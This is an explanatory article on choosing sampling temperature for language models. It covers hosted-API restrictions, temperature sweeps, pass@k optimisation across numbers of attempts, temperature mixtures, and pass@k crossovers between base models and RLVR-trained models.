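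Other kinds of post-training don't guarantee the same tolerance. La Rosa tested 13 open models, all with post-training, on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test that requires some reasoning. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, and Hermes-3, which another developer trained from the same base model, lost 19. (Each benchmark had only 50 questions, so the exact figures are rough, but losses of this size are hard to put down to chance.)

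Longer answers collapse at lower temperatures, as expected from the toy calculation. La Rosa raised the temperature of three models as far as 2.0, and each collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K. Reasoning on MMLU-Pro took about twice as many tokens. This is a reason for caution with long reasoning traces, though the study didn't properly test them, because it ran the models with their thinking modes off except in one spot check.

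Truncation can recover most of the accuracy lost at high temperature. In the temperature-sensitive models that La Rosa tested with truncation, every rule improved accuracy at T = 1.3, and the best rule for each model and benchmark came within six points of the accuracy at 0.7. Choosing the best rule after seeing the scores slightly overstates the recovery. In models that kept their accuracy at 0.7 and 1.0, no truncation rule clearly improved on plain sampling at those temperatures.

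### Which hosted models accept a temperature

Users of several leading reasoning models can no longer choose a temperature while the model is reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out temperature and top-p unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Developers can therefore adjust the temperature of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only with reasoning switched off, and they can't adjust it at all for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't offer the "none" setting.

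Anthropic has gone further and deprecated the temperature setting, according to the *Class* page in its Ruby library reference. Models released after Claude Opus 4.6 return an error for any value other than the default of 1.0. Anthropic confirms this for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives the same rule for that model. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that code setting a temperature can fail when developers move it from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5. A November entry implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

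Some older Claude models accept T = 0, but Anthropic warns that their results will still not be fully deterministic. A hosted model may therefore not show the all-or-nothing behaviour that theory predicts at T = 0. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware can set any temperature, and most of the evidence on temperature comes from such models.

### Running a sweep

Since models differ so much, the most reliable way to choose a temperature is to test several on questions like the ones the model will face. La Rosa's study offers a good template:

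1. Fix the prompt, truncation rule, length limit, grading program and inference software. Switch truncation off for the first sweep, because it can hide the point at which the model starts to fail.
2. Start from the developer's recommended setting and test values on both sides, for example 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Recommendations vary widely. Llama-3.1-8B's default is 0.6, while Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its models.
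3. Ask the same questions at every temperature, with several attempts at each. One attempt is usually enough at T = 0.
4. Compare temperatures question by question. When calculating uncertainty, resample whole questions along with all their attempts.
5. Record the share of answers that hit the length limit and the share with no readable final answer, as well as accuracy.
6. Check the chosen temperature on fresh questions. If five temperatures are equally good and each score has an independent sampling error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

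If no temperature clearly performs best, a low or moderate one is a sensible choice for a single attempt, because it leaves a margin below the temperatures at which the text starts becoming incoherent.

The clearest sign that the temperature is too high is a rise in answers that never finish. La Rosa flagged a model as fragile if, between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, its accuracy fell by at least 15 points, its share of answers that hit the length limit rose by at least 20, or its share of answers with the requested final sentence fell by at least 20. In the six fragile models, the share of MMLU-Pro answers that hit the limit or gave no readable result rose by 26 to 78 points over that range, while the share of finished but wrong answers did not rise. The length-limit and final-sentence checks don't need an answer key, so developers can run them on real users' questions.

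Accuracy alone can hide incoherent output. On GSM8K, when the grading program found no proper final sentence, it took the last number in the text as the model's answer. Incoherent text often contains a number, so a breakdown could look like an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

Unfinished answers can have other causes, including a temperature that is too low. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight. At T = 0, the model got stuck in loops in 28.8% of its answers and hit the length limit in 26.2%. At T = 0.6, those figures fell to 18.0% and 13.2%, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. A length limit can also be too short. OLMo-3 hit La Rosa's limit of 1,024 tokens on 47% of MMLU-Pro questions even at T = 0.7.

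Reading a few of the unfinished answers usually shows why they didn't finish. In the sample that La Rosa checked, every Llama-3.1 answer that hit the length limit at T = 1.3 had degenerated into nonsense, while every one at T = 0.7 was coherent reasoning that needed more tokens. The nonsense calls for a lower temperature or truncation sampling, and the coherent reasoning for a higher length limit.

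## Choosing temperatures for many attempts

The best temperature for one attempt is often too low for a hundred. Chen and colleagues tested an early version of Codex with 679 million parameters on HumanEval, keeping top-p at 0.95. Pass@1 was highest at T = 0.2, and pass@100 was highest at T = 0.8. They attributed this to higher temperatures making the samples more diverse, which helps because pass@k needs only one correct sample. They concluded that evaluators should choose a temperature for the k they care about.

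The pattern is common, but the explanation is incomplete. For any single problem, the best temperature is the same whether the model gets one attempt or a thousand. The best temperature for a whole benchmark changes with the number of attempts only because problems respond differently to temperature, so it can rise, fall or stay the same as attempts increase.

### What the sweeps show

Most later results on code agree with Codex. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) tested temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1 in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. Pass@k improved with temperature and then seemed to level off, and they chose T = 0.9 for experiments with up to 200 samples. In mathematics, *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a strong positive correlation between the number of samples and the best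 temperature for pass@k in two pretrained Gemma models.

The same shift can appear in diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025), the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5 reached its best pass@1 on HumanEval (45.5%) at T = 0.2 and its best pass@5 (60.2%) at T = 1.2. But another diffusion model, Dream-Coder, had its best pass@5 on LiveCodeBench at T = 0.2.

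*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer sweep, also has exceptions. It tested models on the same LiveCodeBench problems in twelve programming languages, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and reports pass@10 for 25 model configurations. T = 1.0 scored highest in 16, 0.6 in seven and 0.2 in two, though many of the differences are under a point. The table gives the average pass@10 over the twelve languages for five of the models.

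| Model | T = 0.2 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33.1 | 36.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 44.0 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 86.2 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 75.9 |

Anyone who raised DeepSeek-R1-0528 to T = 1.0 because they were drawing ten samples would have lost more than five points.

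Coding agents are another possible exception. In *Devstral*, Rozière, Neubig and colleagues (2025) tested a 24-billion-parameter agent on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 100 steps per attempt. Pass@1 was about 43% at all four temperatures they tried. Pass@4 was 62.0% at T = 0.1 and 62.2% at 0.4, but 59.4% at 0.7 and 60.4% at 1.0. They call this pattern counter-intuitive, but it may be due to chance, since a score near 60% on 500 issues has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

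The rise from 43.2% to 62.0% at T = 0.1 is harder to attribute to chance. An agent makes so many choices in one attempt that four attempts can diverge even at a very low temperature. Rozière and colleagues add that agent runs can differ even at T = 0, partly because of things like file timestamps. An agent may therefore not need as high a temperature as a model that writes one short program.

### One problem has one best temperature

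Pass@k for a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This rises with p, so the temperature with the highest p also has the highest pass@k for any k, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in an appendix to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time at T = 0.5 and 3% of the time at T = 1, then T = 1 is better for a single attempt and also for 100 attempts, where pass@100 is 95% compared with 87% at T = 0.5.

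Diversity alone does not raise pass@k. Suppose that at one temperature a model gives the correct answer 1% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 99%. At another temperature, it is still correct 1% of the time, but its wrong answers are spread over hundreds of different ones. The second set of samples is much more diverse, but pass@100 is 63.4% in both cases.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures help partly by producing fewer duplicates. In their experiments, 30 to 40% of the final solutions among 128 samples repeated an earlier one. But when attempts are independent, having fewer duplicates helps only if correct answers become more likely, because replacing a repeated wrong answer with a new wrong answer gains nothing.

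A benchmark score averages over many problems, so whether it is worth losing accuracy on easy problems to gain it on hard ones depends on k. If a model's success rate per attempt on an easy problem drops from 60% to 40%, it will still almost certainly solve the problem within 100 attempts. If its rate on a hard problem rises from 0.5% to 1%, pass@100 on that problem rises from 39% to 63%. At k = 1, the same changes would lose 20 percentage points on the easy problem and gain only half a point on the hard one.

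Slocum and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem from a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO, using 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a set of competition problems. T = 1 did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest ones, higher temperatures did worse with few samples but could overtake T = 1 as the number of samples grew. However, T = 1.2 did badly in nearly every comparison.

Slocum and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the asymmetry, which Jeong (2026) corrects in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* They argue that a higher temperature spreads out the success rates of different problems, and that the curved shape of 1 − (1 − p)^k turns this spread into a higher average. But for the same mean success rate, more spread lowers the average. Two problems with success rates of 50% have an average pass@10 of 99.9%, while two with rates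 of 90% and 10% have an average of 82.6%. A higher temperature helps at large k when the right problems gain from it, which spreading out the success rates doesn't ensure.

### When the best temperature must rise

Jeong gives a condition under which the best temperature for a benchmark can't fall as k grows. Write p for a problem's success rate at the current temperature and p′ for the rate at which p changes as the temperature rises. The problem's pass@k then changes at the rate

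k × (1 − p)^(k−1) × p′

The middle factor is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case in which improving one attempt matters. At k = 10, it is 0.2% for a problem with a 50% success rate and 91% for one with a 1% success rate.

The condition concerns proportional changes. Take all the problems whose current success rate is u, average their p′, and divide by u:

m(u) = (average of p′ over problems with p = u) / u

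Jeong requires that, at every temperature, m(u) never increases as u increases. This means that raising the temperature must give problems with low success rates at least as large a proportional gain as problems with high success rates, or no larger a proportional loss. For example, a change that raises a hard problem's success rate from 1% to 1.2% and lowers an easy one's from 50% to 45% meets the condition.

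If the condition holds, a small rise in temperature that doesn't reduce pass@k at one k won't reduce it at any larger k. If the benchmark's pass@k also has a single peak across temperatures for every k, the best temperature never falls as k grows. Orly and colleagues found single peaks on individual questions, but that doesn't guarantee a single peak for the whole benchmark, because an average of single-peaked curves can have several peaks.

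To prove this, write p′ as p × (p′/p). The slope of the benchmark's pass@k then has the same sign as a weighted average of the proportional changes p′/p, where each problem has weight p(1 − p)^(k−1). Going from k to k + 1 multiplies each weight by 1 − p, which shrinks the weights of easy problems most. If p′/p is larger for harder problems, this raises the weighted average. So if the slope is zero or positive at k, it is also zero or positive at k + 1.

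In Jeong's worked example, half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and temperature runs from 0 to 1:

easy: p = 0.60 − 0.30T  
hard: p = 0.25 + 0.15T

Every easy problem does best at T = 0 and every hard problem at T = 1, for any k. The best compromise moves. At k = 1 the average success rate is 0.425 − 0.075T, so the lowest temperature wins. For larger k, the best temperature is the point where a little more heat would cost as much on the easy problems as it gains on the hard ones:

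0.30 × (0.40 + 0.30T)^(k−1) = 0.15 × (0.75 − 0.15T)^(k−1)

The brackets hold the failure rates of the easy and hard problems. The solutions are T = 0.32 at k = 3, 0.54 at k = 5 and 0.67 at k = 10. As k grows further, the best temperature approaches 0.78, where the two kinds of problem have equal success rates. These are the resulting scores, with the best in each row in bold:

| k | T = 0 | T = 0.32 | T = 0.54 | T = 0.67 | T = 1 |
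| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **42.5%** | 40.1% | 38.5% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 75.7% | **76.6%** | 76.2% | 75.4% | 72.1% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 90.0% | **90.5%** | 90.3% | 87.7% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% | **99.0%** | 98.3% |

The example is simplified, since a real model at T = 0 gets each problem either always right or always wrong, but it shows how flat the scores are around the peak. At k = 10, using the best temperature for k = 5 lowers the score by only about a tenth of a point.

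### When it falls instead

Jeong's other example reverses the pattern. Only a fifth of the problems are easy this time, and both kinds respond strongly to heat:

easy (20%): p = 0.70 − 0.60T  
hard (80%): p = 0.20 + 0.60T

At k = 1, the best temperature is 1 because most of the problems are hard. It falls to 0.97 at k = 2 and 0.72 at k = 3, and approaches 0.42 as k grows. Above 0.42, the model solves the "hard" problems more often than the "easy" ones. At T = 1, it solves the "hard" problems 80% of the time and the "easy" ones only 10% of the time. Extra attempts then help most on the "easy" problems, which make up a fifth of the total and need a lower temperature. At k = 3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.72 raises the score from 84.8% to 88.2%.

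Jeong ran no models, so whether real benchmarks meet the condition is an open question. There is some reason to expect that they often do. In an idealised version of temperature that acts on scores for whole answers, Jeong shows that

rate of change of ln p = (average score of all answers − average score of correct answers) / T²

Raising the temperature helps on problems where the model assigns correct answers a lower score than its average answer. Problems with low success rates will often be like this, because a model tends to succeed when its most likely answer is correct.

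Long solutions could reverse this pattern. Suppose two problems each have a correct path that the model already favours, one 200 tokens long and the other 2,000. In the earlier toy calculation, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 cut the chance of completing 200 tokens without a fatal error from 94% to 72%. Over 2,000 tokens, the same change would cut it from 51% to 4%. The longer problem is harder, and raising the temperature reduces its chance of success by a much larger proportion, which is the opposite of what Jeong's condition requires. On a benchmark with many such problems, a larger k could call for a lower temperature.

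### Splitting the samples across temperatures

If different problems need different temperatures, splitting the attempts across several temperatures can help by covering more problems. A mixture can't beat the best single temperature on any one problem, because some of its attempts have a lower success rate.

Wu and colleagues pooled 1,024 samples per question from each of twelve temperatures between 0.1 and 1.2, plus one sample from T = 0, and counted a question as solved if any sample was correct. The share of questions solved was 7.3 percentage points higher than pass@1,024 at T = 0.6, on average over four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks.

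| Benchmark | Average gain (points) | Range over the four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 3.3 to 16.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 6.7 to 10.0 |
| MATH500 | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.7 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 10.1 | 2.5 to 18.0 |

The mixture used 12,289 samples per question, about 12 times the compute of the baseline, so some of the gain must come from the extra samples. If the model solves a question once in 5,000 attempts at every temperature, it has a 19% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 samples and a 91% chance in 12,289.

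To check this, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples per question from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, all at T = 0.7. The extra samples produced some new correct final answers, but GPT-5, which they used to judge the reasoning, found that these were guesses. The extra samples validly solved no questions beyond those solved with 1,024 samples. The mixture solved two more of the 30 questions, a gain of 6.7 points. This is evidence that changing the temperature can solve questions that extra samples at T = 0.7 can't.

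They are also very little evidence. This model's gain was 13.3 points over T = 0.6 but seems to be only about half that over T = 0.7. Another single temperature might have closed the rest of the gap. The other 19 pairs of model and benchmark have no such check, so it is unknown how much of their gains comes from the larger total.

Guessing inflates the Hi-ToM figures in particular. A model that picked options at random on this multiple-choice test would solve nearly every question given 1,024 attempts. At T = 0.6, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37.0%, while the smaller Qwen3-0.6B solved 71.5%. The larger model was probably repeating the same wrong choices, which a higher temperature can fix without improving its reasoning. Wu and colleagues note that weaker models sometimes solve these questions for spurious reasons, and their GPT-5 check covered only AIME. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain is 6.6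 points.

The claim that a model solves different questions at different temperatures also needs care, because chance can produce the same pattern, as it can when comparing two models. If a model solves a question on average once in 1,024 attempts at each of the twelve positive temperatures, there is only a 0.4% chance that 1,024 samples per temperature will include a success at every one, so it would almost always look as if the model could solve the question only at some temperatures.

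In one case study, Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B find the number of zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. It succeeded in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. They found that the two successful attempts reduced the equation properly, while typical attempts at T = 0.9 relied on guesses from approximate intersection points. But the difference in successes could be due to chance. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 14% of batches of 1,024 samples would contain no successes.

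A mixture doesn't have to use 12 times as much compute. Wu and colleagues found that they could leave out temperatures 0.1 through 0.3, because higher temperatures also produced the solutions found there. They also stopped early on easy questions. Each round adds one sample per temperature, and sampling stops once the same answer has at least 80% of the votes at every temperature. Together, these changes cut the full mixture's compute by an average of 27% for the smallest model and 46% for the largest, with the same results on every benchmark except Hi-ToM. With a reliable verifier, voting is unnecessary because sampling can stop at the first correct answer.

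### Why one tuned temperature comes close

Orly and colleagues made the comparison that Wu and colleagues mostly lack, between a mixture and a single temperature with the same number of samples. They already had each question's success rate at many temperatures. If a mixture gives K₁ attempts to the first temperature, K₂ to the second and so on, the chance of failing a question is

(1 − p₁)^K₁ × (1 − p₂)^K₂ × …

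where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates at those temperatures. Averaging this over questions scores any mixture without new samples, and standard optimisation methods can find a nearly ideal one.

At some values of k, the ideal mixture of temperatures did about 10% better than any single temperature used for every k. Most of that advantage vanished when Orly and colleagues chose the single temperature separately for each k. Splitting the samples evenly across the temperature range did somewhat worse than a finely tuned single temperature, but never very badly, because some samples were always in a suitable range.

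This makes the 7.3 points look less like a benefit of mixing. Wu and colleagues compared their mixture with T = 0.6, which they hadn't tuned for 1,024 samples, and gave the mixture 12 times as many attempts. Orly and colleagues tested some of the same models and benchmarks, and their results suggest that a tuned temperature with the same number of attempts would have scored close to the mixture.

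Part of the explanation is that splitting the samples has a cost. Imagine two questions with narrow peaks at different temperatures. At its own best temperature, the model solves each question with probability P_E, and at the other question's best temperature it practically never does. At a compromise between the two, it solves both with probability P_C. Splitting k attempts evenly gives each question k/2 useful attempts, while the compromise gives each question k weaker ones. When the probabilities are small, splitting fails with a probability of about exp(−P_E × k/2) and the compromise with about exp(−P_C × k). Splitting therefore wins only if

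P_E > 2P_C

With P_E = 1% and k = 200, the chance of solving each question is:

| P_C | Split between two temperatures | All at the compromise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 63.4% | 45.2% |
| 0.4% | 63.4% | 55.1% |
| 0.5% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| 0.6% | 63.4% | 70.0% |
| 0.8% | 63.4% | 79.9% |

A compromise temperature can be the better choice even if it loses nearly half of the peak success rate. Orly and colleagues therefore count a temperature as efficient for a question if it achieves at least half of that question's peak success rate. They found that questions of similar difficulty usually have an efficient temperature in common. Roughly 10 to 20% don't, and this fraction grows only slowly as questions get harder.

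They also argue that splitting when it isn't needed does much more harm than failing to split when it is. That claim doesn't follow from the two-question case. In the table, needless splitting loses 6.6 points at P_C = 0.6%, while failing to split loses 8.3 points at P_C = 0.4%. The argument for a single temperature depends on how much the efficient ranges overlap.

The overlap is weaker between questions of very different difficulty, because the average best temperature changes with difficulty. But only some questions can affect the score at a given k, so this matters less. The table shows how pass@100 changes when a better temperature raises a question's success rate by half.

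| Success rate before | Pass@100 before | Pass@100 after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 77.9% | 14.5 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 13.9% | 4.4 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 |

Temperature matters most for questions of intermediate difficulty, because the model solves much easier ones at almost any reasonable temperature and fails much harder ones at every temperature. Orly and colleagues call this the "Goldilocks" effect. They define a question's hardness as the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of success, which is close to 1/p for small p. They show that an extra attempt helps most when hardness equals k, and that the benefit stays above about a third of its maximum over a roughly twentyfold range of hardness. For k = 100, that range covers questions the model solves between about 0.2% and 3% of the time. Jeong's weights p(1 − p)^(k−1) are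 also largest at p = 1/k, where hardness is close to k.

Changing k therefore changes which questions determine the best temperature. At any one k, those questions are similarly difficult and their efficient temperature ranges mostly overlap, so mixing temperatures adds little.

The tuning questions also don't need to closely match the difficulty of the real ones. Orly and colleagues randomly reweighted questions by difficulty, chose temperatures using the distorted weights, and scored them with the original ones. Even among the most extreme distortions, about 90% reduced performance by less than 10%. The test used the same questions throughout, though, so it provides little evidence about whether temperatures tuned on mathematics work for code.

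### A rule for choosing T

Choose k first, then use the single temperature with the highest pass@k at that k. In practice:

1. Check that a reliable verifier will pick out the correct answer. With an imperfect selector, *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* reports that lower temperatures generally gave better accuracy, and that accuracy fell faster at higher temperatures as samples were added. The best setting for one attempt is then a safer starting point.
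2. Collect test problems like the real ones, and include plenty that the model solves about once in k attempts. Problems that it always or never solves will say almost nothing about the choice.
3. Draw at least k samples per problem, and preferably several times more, at four or five temperatures. For code, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 cover most of the best values in the sweeps above. Go higher only if the model's text stays coherent.
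4. Compute pass@k at each temperature from these samples. If the leading scores are too close to separate, take the lower temperature.
5. Consider a mixture only if important groups of problems have peaks so far apart that any compromise would more than halve their success rates. The existing samples can score it. For each problem, calculate C(n − c, K)/C(n, K) at each temperature, with K as the number of attempts planned there, and multiply the results to estimate the chance that every attempt fails.
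6. If testing isn't possible, split the attempts evenly over several moderate temperatures, for example from 0.4 to 1.0. This will rarely be the best choice, but it avoids betting everything on a bad temperature.

Some hosted reasoning models no longer accept a temperature, so variety has to come from the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that repeated samples often changed only minor details of a program and kept the same flawed idea, even at high temperatures. Their method, PlanSearch, asks the model for observations about a problem, combines them into different plans, and turns each plan into a program. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the pass@200 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 55.6% to 77.0%. Each program took about six times as many tokens as with plain sampling. When both methods used the same number of tokens, PlanSearch started to do better at around 10,000 tokens per problem.

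## Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually raises a model's pass@1. It may do this by teaching the model to solve new problems, or only by making it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by comparing pass@k before and after training, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models had higher pass@k at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k grew.

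### How to read a crossover

The crossover point is the value of k at which the starting model's pass@k overtakes the reinforcement-trained model's. For example, on a benchmark with two problems, the starting model might solve problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training might then raise the rate on A to 80% but lower the rate on B to 0.1%.

| k | Starting model: A | B | Average | Trained model: A | B | Average |
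| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 80.0% | 0.1% | 40.1% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 9.6% | 49.4% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 11 | 91.4% | 10.5% | 50.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% | 81.6% |

The trained model scores much higher at k = 1 because of A. Within ten attempts, the starting model usually solves A too, so B matters more and more, and the curves cross at k = 11.

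If the true curves cross like this, training must have lowered the success rate on at least one problem, because otherwise the trained model's pass@k would be at least as high as the original model's at every k. Training can also lower some success rates without making the curves cross, because gains on other problems can offset the losses.

The crossover point is a poor measure of how bad the loss is. If training had cut the rate on B to exactly zero, the curves would still cross at k = 11. The two cases separate only at much larger k, where a model with a 0.1% rate eventually catches up while a model with a zero rate stays at 50%.

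The right-hand end of a plot has a simple meaning if k equals n, the number of samples per problem. Each problem then counts as 1 if any sample solved it and 0 otherwise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, writes the gap between the curves at this point as

(problems only the trained model solved − problems only the starting model solved) / all problems

### Earlier signs

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) had already reported a similar pattern. It introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them. It then standardises each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive standardised scores more likely and those with negative ones less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are correct,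 the correct ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every standardised score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 92% of the time on a question that the model solves in 1% of attempts.

The DeepSeekMath team started from an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and scored answers with a learned reward model instead of a program. At T = 0.7, on GSM8K and MATH, reinforcement learning improved majority voting but not pass@k, and the pass@k curves met after a few samples. *DeepSeekMath* attributes the improvement to a higher probability of correct answers that the model could already produce, not to better fundamental capabilities. It suggests that the choice of training questions may be part of the reason, since they all came from the earlier instruction-tuning stage.

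Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in code, in the 2024 paper that introduced PlanSearch. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and two Llama 3.1 models. The base versions had lower pass@1 but often matched or exceeded the tuned ones at large k. All three models showed this pattern on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems, but only the DeepSeek model did on the harder LiveCodeBench. These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, so they can't show which stage caused the change.

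They also found an easy way to use the base models' variety. Each problem comes with a few public tests, and discarding programs that failed them almost always raised a base model's pass@1 above its tuned version's unfiltered pass@1.

### What Yue and colleagues compared

The main comparisons covered mathematics, code and questions about images:

| Task | Starting model | RLVR version |
| --- | --- | --- |
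| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, and Llama-3.1-8B (base models) | SimpleRL-Zoo |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B (base models) | Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M (already post-trained) | CodeR1-Zero |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (already post-trained) | DeepCoder-14B |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (already post-trained) | Their own version, trained on geometry problems |

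SimpleRL-Zoo used GRPO on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. For the code models, RLVR started from post-trained models because it tends to be unstable and less effective for code when applied to a base model. The code results therefore show what RLVR changed in models whose output earlier training may already have narrowed, but not how far the final models are from their base models.

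Yue and colleagues sampled at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95 with no worked examples, as described earlier. They drew 128 samples per problem for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 for AIME 2024 and AMC23. The largest k on each plot equals the number of samples, so the curves are least reliable at their right-hand ends.

### The curves and how firm they are

The base models overtook their RLVR versions on every mathematics benchmark, usually at a k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but lost that lead as k increased. The code and image comparisons showed the same pattern. Lower entropy explains only part of the gap, since raising an RLVR model's temperature to match its base model's entropy helped only slightly.

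A model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the RLVR model. On AIME 2024, after removing questions that were easy to guess, they found one for 5 of 6 problems for the base model (leaving out one ambiguous case) and 4 of 6 for the RLVR model. Guessing alone therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, though the AIME sample is tiny. Code provides a further check, because a guess will almost never pass every unit test.

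Yang tested whether such crossovers could be noise by computing a 95% band around the whole curve of differences between the two models. Separate error bars at each k can't show this, because neighbouring points on a pass@k curve come from the same samples. Yang counted a crossover as established only if the band lay entirely above zero at some small k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

The retest of the four SimpleRL-Zoo pairs used 1,000 mathematics problems and 128 samples per problem. In all four pairs, the two models' pass@k curves visibly crossed between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7B pair met the criterion, by less than a tenth of a point, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models. Yang also tested four other RLVR models on 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. The table gives the RLVR model's lead in percentage points and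 omits the Llama pair.

| RLVR model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossover established? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | +14.5 | −2.5 | Barely |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 14B | +14.3 | −1.7 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | +14.8 | −2.1 | No |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

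The losses at k = 128 are much smaller than the gains at k = 1, and a thousand problems are barely enough to detect them. The SimpleRL-Zoo crossovers still seem likely to be real because all four go in the same direction, although they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be because they share the same problems. AceReason stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 128, so crossovers are common but not universal in the range people usually test.

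The token limit can also create or hide a crossover. DeepScaleR's starting model writes longer answers than DeepScaleR, and a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of its answers, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves didn't cross by k = 64 at this limit, but they crossed at k = 27 with 16,000 tokens and at k = 15 with 32,000. Only the last crossover met Yang's criterion. The token limit is unlikely to explain the SimpleRL-Zoo results for the Qwen models, where even 8,000 tokens cut off fewer than 2% of answers either before or after training.

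Yue and colleagues say on their project page that they don't claim RLVR can never extend a model's reasoning. They add that larger models or more training data might change the result. Their conference slides show the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a stronger RLVR model from June 2025.

### More training, fewer problems solved

To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH, sampling eight answers per problem at T = 1. They tested checkpoints on the training problems, 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and MATH500. Each table cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@256.

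| Checkpoint | Omni-MATH, training | Omni-MATH, test | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On the test problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, a net loss of 42 problems. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 on the test problems rose by only 3.2 points, compared with 16.4 on the training problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4 points, most of its total decline. The model also solved fewer of the training problems within 256 attempts than it had before training.

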